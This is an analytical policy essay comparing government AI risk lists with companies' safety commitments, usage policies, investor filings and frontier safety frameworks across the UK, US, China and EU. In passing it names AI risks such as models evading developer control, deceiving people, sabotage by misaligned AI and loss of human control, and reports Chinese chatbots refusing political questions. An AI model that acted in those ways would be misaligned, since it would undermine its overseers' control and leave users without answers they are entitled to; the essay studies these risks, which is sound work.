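One view is that this history amounts to regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Non-profits and trade unions criticised the Bletchley summit's guest list in an open letter on 30 October 2023, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. In a statement published by the UK Parliament that September, a minister had called industry collaboration the "backbone" of Britain's approach to AI safety.

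Companies can benefit from a list without deleting anything from it, by supplying headings for work that they already do or expect to find easy. Anthropic wrote that its 2023 commitments mainly concerned future models and did "not alter current uses of Claude". If a government puts a policy like that at the top of its list, companies can do well under that heading without changing the products people use today. Anthropic's *Policy Recap Q4 2023* openly expresses the hope that the company's policy will be "a prototype for potential regulatory approaches". METR revised its own post in October 2023 after readers worried that people would mistake voluntary policies for a good substitute for regulation.

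The opposing view is that officials can't write useful questions without help from people who have built and tested the models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments know much less than industry and that this has led to mistakes. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, left out foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which chatbots run. METR expected experience with voluntary policies to improve regulation, though it thought outsiders would probably demand higher standards than developers set for themselves.

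Kolt and colleagues include researchers at Google DeepMind, so their proposal is an example of industry helping to design reporting categories. As a safeguard, independent experts would advise governments on what companies should report. Companies would still provide the information but would have less control over the categories.

The British case looks more like officials borrowing the companies' expertise than companies capturing the process. Officials widened the range of harms, added two headings, recommended tests for bias and discrimination, and suggested that companies give governments details of a model before training it. This is fairly weak evidence against capture, however, because the list was voluntary and companies had little reason to contest items they could ignore. They have more to gain from lobbying when rules are binding.

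### What drafting history does to claims about cause

A template can't have started a practice that a company adopted before anyone proposed the template. It may still have spread the practice to other companies, led companies to publish it sooner, or kept it going. Testing for each effect requires a different comparison. For instance, to show that the British heading spread responsible scaling, a researcher would have to look at developers that were not already preparing such a policy in September 2023.

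Relying on publication dates alone can also lead researchers to underestimate a template's effect. Companies that help to draft a template know what it will contain and may change their policies before officials publish it. Anthropic sent its answers to the British government three weeks before the paper came out. A difference-in-differences study that used the publication date as its starting point would count such early changes as part of the company's normal behaviour.

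The best evidence that a template influenced companies would come from the parts they did not supply. In the British case, these might include searching training data for dangerous material and sharing risk assessments with governments. If companies with no earlier record of these practices adopted them after October 2023 and described them in the government's words, the template would be a plausible cause. Thresholds and readiness to pause are much weaker evidence, because METR and Anthropic had published both ideas in September 2023.

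## Scoring studies: company replies to the 2023 UK and White House requests

Two groups of researchers have scored AI companies against official lists. One scored six companies' replies to the UK's 2023 request, and the other scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House. The scores show which items companies addressed well and which they neglected, but they are a poor guide to how much safety work a company does overall, because the researchers gave points only for items on the lists.

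### The review of the UK replies

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, reviewed the British replies. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, published it. Fifteen people, including academics, forecasters and specialists in AI regulation, compared each reply with the government's 42 practices. They gave 2 points for each practice the company met, 1 for each it might have met and 0 for each it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score.

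| Company | Score | Approximate points | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data input controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
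| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights; monitoring of misuse |

About one point separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the difference between "maybe meets" and "meets" on a single practice. Anthropic leads by about six points. But responsible capability scaling alone was worth 14 points, and only Anthropic had published such a policy before the list came out, so Anthropic's high score is weak evidence that the list changed the company's behavior.

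The government released the replies on a Friday, and the reviewers published their review by the following Wednesday, when the summit opened. The companies wrote their replies before the government published the 42 practices, although some may have seen drafts. A missing answer could therefore mean that a company didn't do something or that it didn't know anyone would ask. The UK Government said that best practices for frontier AI safety had "not yet been established".

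### How the wording affected the answers

All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety". The reviewers suspected that the wording was too broad. Google DeepMind's reply describes teams working on interpretability (understanding how models work internally), robustness, privacy, and the risks of persuasion and of people treating AI systems as human, but a company with a far smaller programme could earn the same two points.

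More specific practices were harder to meet. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data and sharing the results of its own audits. None met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. Google DeepMind mentioned tracking a model's deployments so it could roll them back, but only as something it was considering for riskier models in future.

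Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that Anthropic seems to have thought the heading "data input controls and audits" referred only to data from users, so its reply did not explain how it collected or audited training data. The description that the UK Government published on 27 October clearly refers to training data, but Anthropic had sent its answers on 5 October. The points it lost here are therefore weak evidence of how carefully it handled training data.

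Google DeepMind read the same heading as a question about training data. Its researchers had to submit a request to a dedicated data team, which started a review of the data's origins, content and licence. This section of the reply doesn't mention the government's main concern, data that could give a model dangerous capabilities. The company may have screened for such data without saying so, or it may have described its existing legal and ethical review because that fitted the heading well enough.

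Meta's low score partly reflects a disagreement about what safety requires. Meta releases the weights of many of its models, so it can't keep those weights secret or monitor everything people do with them. The reviewers acknowledged that the points Meta lost on security and misuse touched on the debate over open models. Someone who thinks open release makes AI safer, because more people can inspect the models, would object to the headings as well as the score.

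### What the request left out

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours an indefinite pause in progress towards smarter-than-human AI, commented on the request and the replies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. He thought most of the nine headings were reasonable but called independent risk assessment "glaringly missing". The government had recommended that outsiders verify a company's own risk management process, but Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate the risk itself, separately from the benefits the company hoped to bring. Their estimate would help determine whether the company should be allowed to continue.

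Actuaries usually work from records of past losses, and there are none for the disasters that worry Soares most, so a panel's estimates would depend heavily on its members' assumptions. But his complaint about the request doesn't depend on the panel's accuracy. Without a heading for independent assessment, a company could answer every question using only its own view of how dangerous its models were.

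Soares also disliked the research heading, "Identify and address the emerging risks", because it suggested to him that companies would watch for problems and fix them one at a time. He would have preferred a heading on technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), because it would leave more room to conclude that the whole approach to building AI had to change.

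Matthew Gray, whose comments appear in the same article, had read the replies more closely. He found little to evaluate unless a company disputed the questions or gave an obviously bad answer. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of flaws and another offered $20,000, but he couldn't tell whether the difference mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. He thought a serious comparison would have to include the companies' track records and other statements.

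Gray also noticed that Microsoft never mentioned biological risks, nuclear risks or catastrophes. Google DeepMind cited help with assembling a bioweapon as an example of a flaw that outsiders might report. The Leverhulme reviewers nonetheless gave the two companies the same score, which was possible because the UK list consisted mostly of practices rather than harms.

Soares and Gray both ranked OpenAI close to Anthropic and well ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Leverhulme reviewers scored OpenAI one percentage point below Google DeepMind. This is partly because Gray gave OpenAI credit for a specific, testable plan to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years, even though he considered it unrealistic. The Leverhulme reviewers also called OpenAI's safety research excellent, but their scale allowed no more than two points for any practice.

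### Why these scores miss unlisted work

A company's score in the Leverhulme review is its points on the 42 practices divided by 84. Suppose a company has 63 points and also employs 20 people on safety work that none of the 42 practices describes. It could then make any of these choices:

| Choice | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 20 people on unlisted work | 63 | 75% |
| Double the unlisted team to 40 people | 63 | 75% |
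| Close the unlisted team | 63 | 75% |
| Move the 20 people to listed work and turn three "maybes" into "meets" | 66 | 79% |

Only the last choice improves the score, even if the unlisted work was more valuable. A company that wanted a better score would have a reason to move the team, but the scores alone can't show whether any company did.

Adding a practice to the list would change companies' percentage scores. If the reviewers had included independent risk assessment as a 43rd practice, the maximum would have been 86 points. A company with 63 points would have fallen to 73% if it had no such assessment and risen to 76% if it had one.

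Google DeepMind's reply to the UK request ends with a long section called "AI for Good", about uses of AI in biology, climate and energy, which fits none of the UK's nine headings. The White House list did include a commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, and Google earned a point for research of this kind in the study that scored companies on that list.

### The White House commitments

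That study is Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). It covers all 16 companies that signed the commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. A shortened version appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the White House's wording. They searched company documents by hand and with an AI search tool, and counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each item its documents showed it had met, and nothing for work it had done without publishing evidence.

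Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and item, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two initially agreed on 76% of them. Companies met about half of the items, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scoring was therefore far from arbitrary, but many individual scores were open to argument.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The order depends partly on how many items the researchers drew from each commitment, such as seven for public reporting and two for third-party reporting. If each commitment counts equally, Microsoft overtakes Google, by 74% to 72%.

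| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Third-party reporting of vulnerabilities | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir, a data analytics company, inconsistently. Palantir gets zero in the text, which produces the 17% average in the abstract, but full marks in the table of results, which raises the average to 23%. Model weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment with either average.

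The high score for watermarking is partly an artefact of the scoring. Half of the companies made no models that produced sound or images, so they had nothing to label, and the researchers gave each of them the full four points, as many as Apple earned in total. But the eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

Vague wording was a problem here too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies met the item on joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only seven showed that they belonged to a forum whose members actually shared information about risks.

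The two studies' scores can't be compared to show how companies changed over time. Meta scored 48% in the British review and 67% in the study by Wang and colleagues, but the studies used different lists, and Wang and colleagues searched many documents, while the Leverhulme reviewers mainly judged a single reply. Neither study measured what companies were doing before officials wrote the lists. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

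### Listed work that companies neglected

The low scores suggest that listing a practice isn't enough to make companies adopt it. Security for model weights was on both the British and American lists, yet 11 of the 16 companies showed no public evidence of meeting any part of the White House commitment, according to the paper's text. Some may have had good security and not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Others largely didn't develop models and had few weights to protect.

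Third-party reporting is better evidence, because companies have little reason to keep their reward schemes secret. This commitment asked them to offer rewards to outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems, and a reward nobody knows about attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero. All had signed in September 2023 or later, and seven had had at least 15 months to announce a scheme. Salesforce pointed to its existing reward programme but didn't say that it covered AI.

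A company can do red teaming without testing every area the White House named, which included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of tests in all of the areas. Eight other companies got a point for internal or external red teaming, or both, without showing that they had covered the whole list.

There is some evidence on the other side. Google DeepMind told the British government that it had extended its reward programme to flaws in AI systems "in line with" its White House commitment. This links a specific expansion of the company's work to a specific commitment, though it doesn't prove that the commitment caused the change. People interviewed for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article on the news site Transformer, also defended the commitments as a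 fast and flexible first step that let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies.

The White House commitments carried no penalties and required no progress reports, so their results may not apply to binding templates. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient, fit each company's role and require regular public reports showing whether the commitments had changed what companies did. They praised Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, which matches the company's actions to its promises but doesn't show whether it would have taken those actions anyway.

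### What has changed since 2023

The biggest gap found by the Leverhulme review has narrowed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lost points because they had no published scaling policy, have since released frontier safety frameworks. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's 2025 update added methods for dealing with models that might deceive people. Meta, the lowest scorer, now has a Frontier AI Framework too. These policies would probably earn the companies more points today, but they can't be attributed to the British request alone, because governments asked for them again at Seoul in 2024.

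Companies have also given governments more access to their models, an area where none of the six did particularly well in 2023. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Anthropic later gave American and British government testers versions of its models without safeguards, internal documents, and data from its safety filters, according to its own *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas with the UK's AI Security Institute for joint research (Google DeepMind, 2025).

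Voluntary access can also lapse. In September 2026 the British institute did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Neither side said the relationship had ended. A reviewer scoring Anthropic on sharing information with governments could have reached quite different results in September 2025 and September 2026, although the company's signed commitments were the same throughout.

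## Document comparisons: risks named by governments and risks named by companies

Scoring studies check companies against an official list, so they can't detect risks that companies name but governments leave out. Another method is to record every risk named in government and company documents and compare the two sets. If official lists influence what companies write, the overlap should be greatest where a list is legally binding. If lists also narrow companies' attention, companies should name few risks that their governments haven't named.

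### Company usage policies and government rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Virtue AI, Stanford and several other institutions, compares eight government policies with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The government policies are the EU's data protection law and AI Act, the October 2023 US executive order on AI, and five Chinese rules. The company policies are mostly terms of use that restrict what customers may do with a model. The researchers read every line without help from language models and found 314 risks, which they sorted into 45 broader categories.

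The companies agreed more on the categories than on the details. Every company's policy mentioned harassment, for example, but none named more than six of the 11 kinds that the researchers recorded across all the documents.

These documents reveal little about safety work, because a usage policy is a set of prohibitions for customers. The researchers warned that a policy's coverage did not indicate how much effort a company put into reducing risks. They left out frontier safety frameworks because they wanted prohibitions they could compare with legal ones. Their results also describe mid-2024, before the EU code, California's SB 53 or China's current standard existed.

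### The close match in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, a binding regulation from 2023, covered 20 of the 45 categories. Baidu and DeepSeek were the only companies in the study that officially offered services in mainland China, and each company's policies covered more than 90% of those 20 categories. The gaps were in unsafe autonomous operation and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. Both companies' disclaimers made users bear the risks of using the service, which may protect the companies in court but doesn't make their medical advice safer.

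Four categories appeared only in these two companies' policies: offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and fraudulent schemes. Disrupting social order includes "subverting state authority" and "damaging state interests". Two commercial companies are unlikely to have devised those prohibitions independently, so the government almost certainly influenced their policies. The direction of influence is much clearer here than in the British case, where METR and Anthropic had published the main ideas before the government did.

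Unfair market practices are a more revealing case because the EU and US documents also named them, but no Western company's policy did. An official mention is evidently not enough to get a risk into company policies. Differences in legal force may explain the omission. China's measures were already in effect, while most of the AI Act was not, and the US order mainly instructed federal agencies. But Western lawyers may have thought that a general ban on illegal activity covered unfair market practices, and two Chinese companies are too few to rule that out.

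DeepSeek's terms for its online service covered nearly all of the 17 categories of harmful content, while the licence for its downloadable model covered only five in detail. This would make sense if the company wrote the longer list for Chinese regulators, who supervise services offered to the public. But Meta gave its downloadable Llama models a more detailed policy than its own AI service, so regulation can't be the only reason such documents differ. Products also matter. Stability AI, known for its image generators, was the only company to name non-consensual nudity.

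### Risks that only one side named

The US executive order said that companies and others should not use AI in ways that undermine workers' rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance of workers or cause harmful disruption to employment. No company policy in the study mentioned any of these risks.

This is weak evidence that companies neglected the problem. A developer that sells software for automating office work is unlikely to forbid its customers from replacing office workers, even if it employs economists to study the effects. The order also put little pressure on companies, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

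The Chinese and American lists differed in content as well as legal force, so comparing them does not establish that companies follow binding lists and ignore voluntary ones. China's measures dealt largely with what a chatbot says, which its developer can filter, while the American passage on workers dealt with what employers do, which a developer can hardly control. A fair test would compare a binding rule with a voluntary one about the same risk.

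The range of risks in company policies counts against the simplest version of the narrowing claim, that companies name only the risks governments name. Together, the company policies covered 44 of the 45 categories, missing only harm to workers, while the EU documents covered 23, the US order 20 and the Chinese rules 23. Only seven of the EU's 23 came with mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Company policies also covered some harms in more detail, including the use of chatbots to promote self-harm, which government texts were often not specific enough to address.

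Even DeepSeek, which operated under the most detailed rules, covered more than 70% of the categories, at least eight more than the Chinese rules contained. But DeepSeek also served Europe and the United States, and may have added some of the extra categories for regulators there.

However, a lawyer can add a prohibition to a usage policy in a few minutes without taking anyone away from other work, so these documents would probably stay broad even if safety teams were concentrating on fewer risks. The study also has almost no information about change over time, except for OpenAI, where the researchers read policies from both 2023 and 2024. By 2024, the company had dropped its prohibitions on depicting violence and on military uses, shortened its section on security and added more about political manipulation. The researchers thought this might reflect a change of focus or legal strategy. Anyone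 comparing policies before and after a new official list would have to allow for revisions like these, which companies make for their own reasons.

### How China turns 31 risks into tests

Chinese regulators rely on a standard for generative AI services as well as on usage policies. The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaced a February 2024 technical document, which the 2024 comparison used. One appendix of the standard names the 31 risks, and another describes the test materials a company should build to look for them.

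| Material | Minimum size | Risks or topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library, updated weekly | 10,000 keywords | 200 keywords for each of eight risks under "socialist core values"; 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination |
| Questions that might draw out harmful content, updated monthly | 2,000 questions | All 31 risks: 50 questions for each of the 17 above and 20 for each of the other 14 |
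| Questions the model should refuse, updated monthly | 500 questions | The same 17 risks, with 20 questions each |
| Questions the model should answer, updated monthly | 500 questions | Ordinary questions about China's political system, history and culture, and about gender, age, work and health |

The company then draws at least 1,000 questions from the main bank and checks the model's answers, once by hand and once with software. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The model should also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is meant to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is meant to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything that mentions politics.

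These figures give some of the listed risks much more weight than others. A company must write at least 50 questions about inciting people to overthrow the socialist system but only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health. The 90% pass mark also applies to all the answers together. Suppose a company has 2,000 questions, 20 of them about health. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of these, and a model that gave a dangerous answer to every one would lose only one percentage point. So although a company must test for every listed risk, its model can do badly on one and still pass.

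The standard is a recommendation, but it has force because providers must register before they can offer many services to the public. The 2024 version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, came from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It told providers to carry out the safety assessment and submit a report when they registered. The current version also states that it supports registration. Companies adopt such standards in advance so that they can pass the regulator's assessment, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2025). In the index, experts grade AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

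Chinese officials also test models themselves. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that staff of the Cyberspace Administration of China would question models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company said its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed later after some guesswork. Euronews also reported that the rules had led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

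This is better evidence of an effect on companies' work than any match between documents, because someone has to write thousands of test questions and revise them every month, and anyone who uses the chatbots can see their refusals. The evidence doesn't show that every company does all the work. CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. There is also no record of what the people who build these question banks would otherwise have done, so the standard's effect on work it doesn't list is unknown.

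Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other AI companies were among the roughly 40 organisations that helped draft the 2025 version. These companies may have influenced the methods and pass marks, but they are less likely to have proposed the political risks at the top of the list.

### Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index

The Chinese list is long but barely covers the dangers that dominate the EU code and California's law. Its 31 risks do not include loss of control over an AI system, and none specifically concerns help with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that no national Chinese regulation or standard, binding or recommended, explicitly addressed frontier AI risks. A draft standard in Shanghai mentioned models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy themselves, but its testing requirements covered only cyberattacks.

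Expert reviewers praised Chinese companies for practices that the law required, and the institute concluded that binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave them "stronger baseline accountability" than Western companies on some measures. But DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got an F, and Z.ai a D-, for safety frameworks, which Chinese law did not require and none of the three had published.

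Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation for poor grades in existential safety, the part of the index about preparing for extreme risks from future AI, because the American companies Meta and xAI also got an F there. At least one Chinese company also did more than the law lists. Z.ai was the only company of the eight that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, even though China had no national rules on assessing frontier risks.

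The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer the institute's survey. The institute noted that voluntary public commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies often follow draft laws and government standards. A missing document may therefore partly reflect a different way of dealing with regulators. The index also reflects the institute's own priorities. One measure is whether a company has endorsed the institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

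The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) was harsher. It attributed the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It added that relying entirely on government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. If that is right, these companies are waiting for the government to list a risk before they work on it. The rules would be crowding out work on unlisted risks only if the companies would have done more of it without them.

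The French company Mistral came last in the same edition, although the EU has some of the world's most extensive AI rules. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Mistral's result is therefore better evidence about rules without enforcement than about what European regulators can achieve.

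### Risks described to investors

Companies also describe AI risks in their annual reports to investors. A test called materiality determines whether a topic is important enough to include. In the United States, public companies file a 10-K, which must cover the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A harm to other people belongs in the report only if it could also hurt the business, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

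*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The paper then examined the AI passages from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology companies. On average, a filing contained 11 sentences on legal risks and eight on competition, but only five on risks to society. None of the 50 companies mentioned environmental harm or job losses from AI, or AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

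Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was one of the 50. Google DeepMind had published a frontier safety framework about dangerous capabilities in May 2024, so people at the company were working on the subject even though Alphabet's filing for that year didn't mention it. The subject was left out because the filing had a different purpose and audience.

The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people, such as criminals who misuse AI, and rarely discussed their own role in creating the risk. Legal liability may explain some of this, because a company that admits to a flaw in its model could provide evidence for a later lawsuit against it.

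The British evidence is more recent and covers more companies in detail. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The table shows the percentage of all reports that mentioned each kind of AI risk.

| AI risk | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and strategy | 1.7% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 25.7% |
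| Operations and technical failures | 1.6% | 24.2% |
| Regulation | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Reputation and ethics | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Suppliers | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Environment | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.0% | 2.7% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the language model and a human reader often assigned different categories to the same passage. The overall order is more reliable and resembles the American one, with risks to the business at the top. Workforce effects appeared in about a fifth of the British reports that mentioned any AI risk, whereas the American sample contained no mention of job losses. This difference may be partly a matter of definition, since a company that worries about finding staff with AI skills is describing an effect on its workforce but not a harm to workers.

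The list of risks grew much faster than the detail about them. In 2025, 41.2% of British reports mentioned AI as a risk, but Jaworski and Sutton rated the discussion as substantive in only 4.3%. A substantive discussion had to explain how the harm might occur and give a concrete detail of the response, such as a specific control or a measurable target. Most of the others named a risk without explaining how it might arise or what the company was doing about it. Companies may have had little to report, or they may have kept the details private to avoid lawsuits and alarmed investors.

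Official guidance can lengthen these passages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which American companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the financial regulator issued guidelines on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality improved.

The British data contain a similar hint. UK companies on both the London Stock Exchange's Main Market and AIM, its market for smaller companies, must describe their principal risks, but AIM companies are exempt from several other disclosure and governance rules. AI risk appeared in 57.8% of Main Market companies' 2025 reports but only 6.4% of AIM companies'. AIM companies were also less likely to report using AI, but that gap was much smaller, at 30.4% against 55.6%. The stricter rules may explain part of the difference in risk reporting, but Main Market companies are also larger and can afford more people to write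 their reports.

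## Frontier safety frameworks before and after official risk lists

Usage policies and annual reports contain little about how companies test their models, but frontier safety frameworks are more closely tied to that testing. Several large developers published frameworks before the EU and California settled their definitions of the most serious risks, and have since revised those frameworks. If official lists affect what companies treat as safety, the revisions should show some of the effect.

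### What companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them and give specific examples. It would also describe the company's safeguards and what the company would do if a model reached a threshold. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

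The commitments left companies to choose which risks to treat as severe, though companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The companies separately affirmed existing good practices, such as red teaming for "severe and novel threats" and research on societal risks.

Another four companies joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025, when SaferAI, a non-profit, assessed them all in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

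Although companies could choose their own risks, they mostly chose the same ones. Nine of the 12 frameworks covered two to four areas, typically drawn from cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One likely reason is imitation, since many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Seoul format, which requires thresholds, may be another. Thresholds are easier to write for help with a known type of weapon than for a harm that builds up slowly or that nobody has thought of yet, so the format could favour some risks without naming any.

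### The EU and American definitions

The EU code's safety chapter, reproduced as the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines its four compulsory risks mainly by what a model might enable:

- **CBRN:** attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes weapons much easier to develop or much more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
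- **Cyber offence:** large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

California's definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and a risk must satisfy both. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

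- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The single-incident rule also excludes harms spread across many users. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated cases, no single case would exceed the threshold of 50.

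| Possible harm | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon | Compulsory risk | Covered above the damage threshold |
| A model helps human hackers attack a power grid | Compulsory risk | No matching clause if people direct the attack |
| A model escapes its developer's control | Compulsory risk | Covered above the damage threshold |
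| A model manipulates a large population | Compulsory risk | No matching clause, unless it also commits a listed crime unsupervised |
| A model worsens many users' mental health | The company decides whether the risk is systemic | No matching clause |

New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also counted a harm only if the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, a narrower standard than California's (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). The final version follows California's law on both points, so a company that has adapted its framework to California's list has no new risks to add for New York.

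### How six companies' frameworks changed

The table compares the risks in each company's framework before the final EU code of July 2025 with those in a later version. Most of the dates for the 2025 versions come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

| Company | Before the lists | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: CBRN weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations under assessment | July 2026: chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | **Added:** sabotage by misaligned AI. **Dropped:** radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber. **In a separate compliance document:** CBRN, cyber, sabotage and loss of control, manipulation |
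| OpenAI | April 2025: biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The same framework remains the basis of its approach | **In a separate compliance document:** CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: CBRN weapons; cyber; automated AI research; deceptive models | September 2025: the same areas and harmful manipulation | **Added:** manipulation |
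| Meta | February 2025: cyber; chemical and biological weapons | July 2025: the same areas | None in the risks named |
| Microsoft | February 2025: CBRN weapons; cyber; advanced autonomy | No later version compared | Unknown |
| xAI | February 2025 draft: malicious use, including biological weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | August 2025: the same areas | **Dropped:** specific capability thresholds |

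The later Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks in the table date from 2025, so it omits any risks these companies added in 2026. All three, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The timing suggests the deadlines affected what companies wrote. But the institute found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

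Manipulation is the clearest addition. The EU code requires signatories to cover it, California's SB 53 omits it, and Google DeepMind added it about two months after the final code appeared. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that its new Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, shortly before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties, Anthropic was using almost the same sentence with "harmful manipulation" added. The EU list is the most likely reason, although Anthropic may have been studying manipulation before adding it to this summary.

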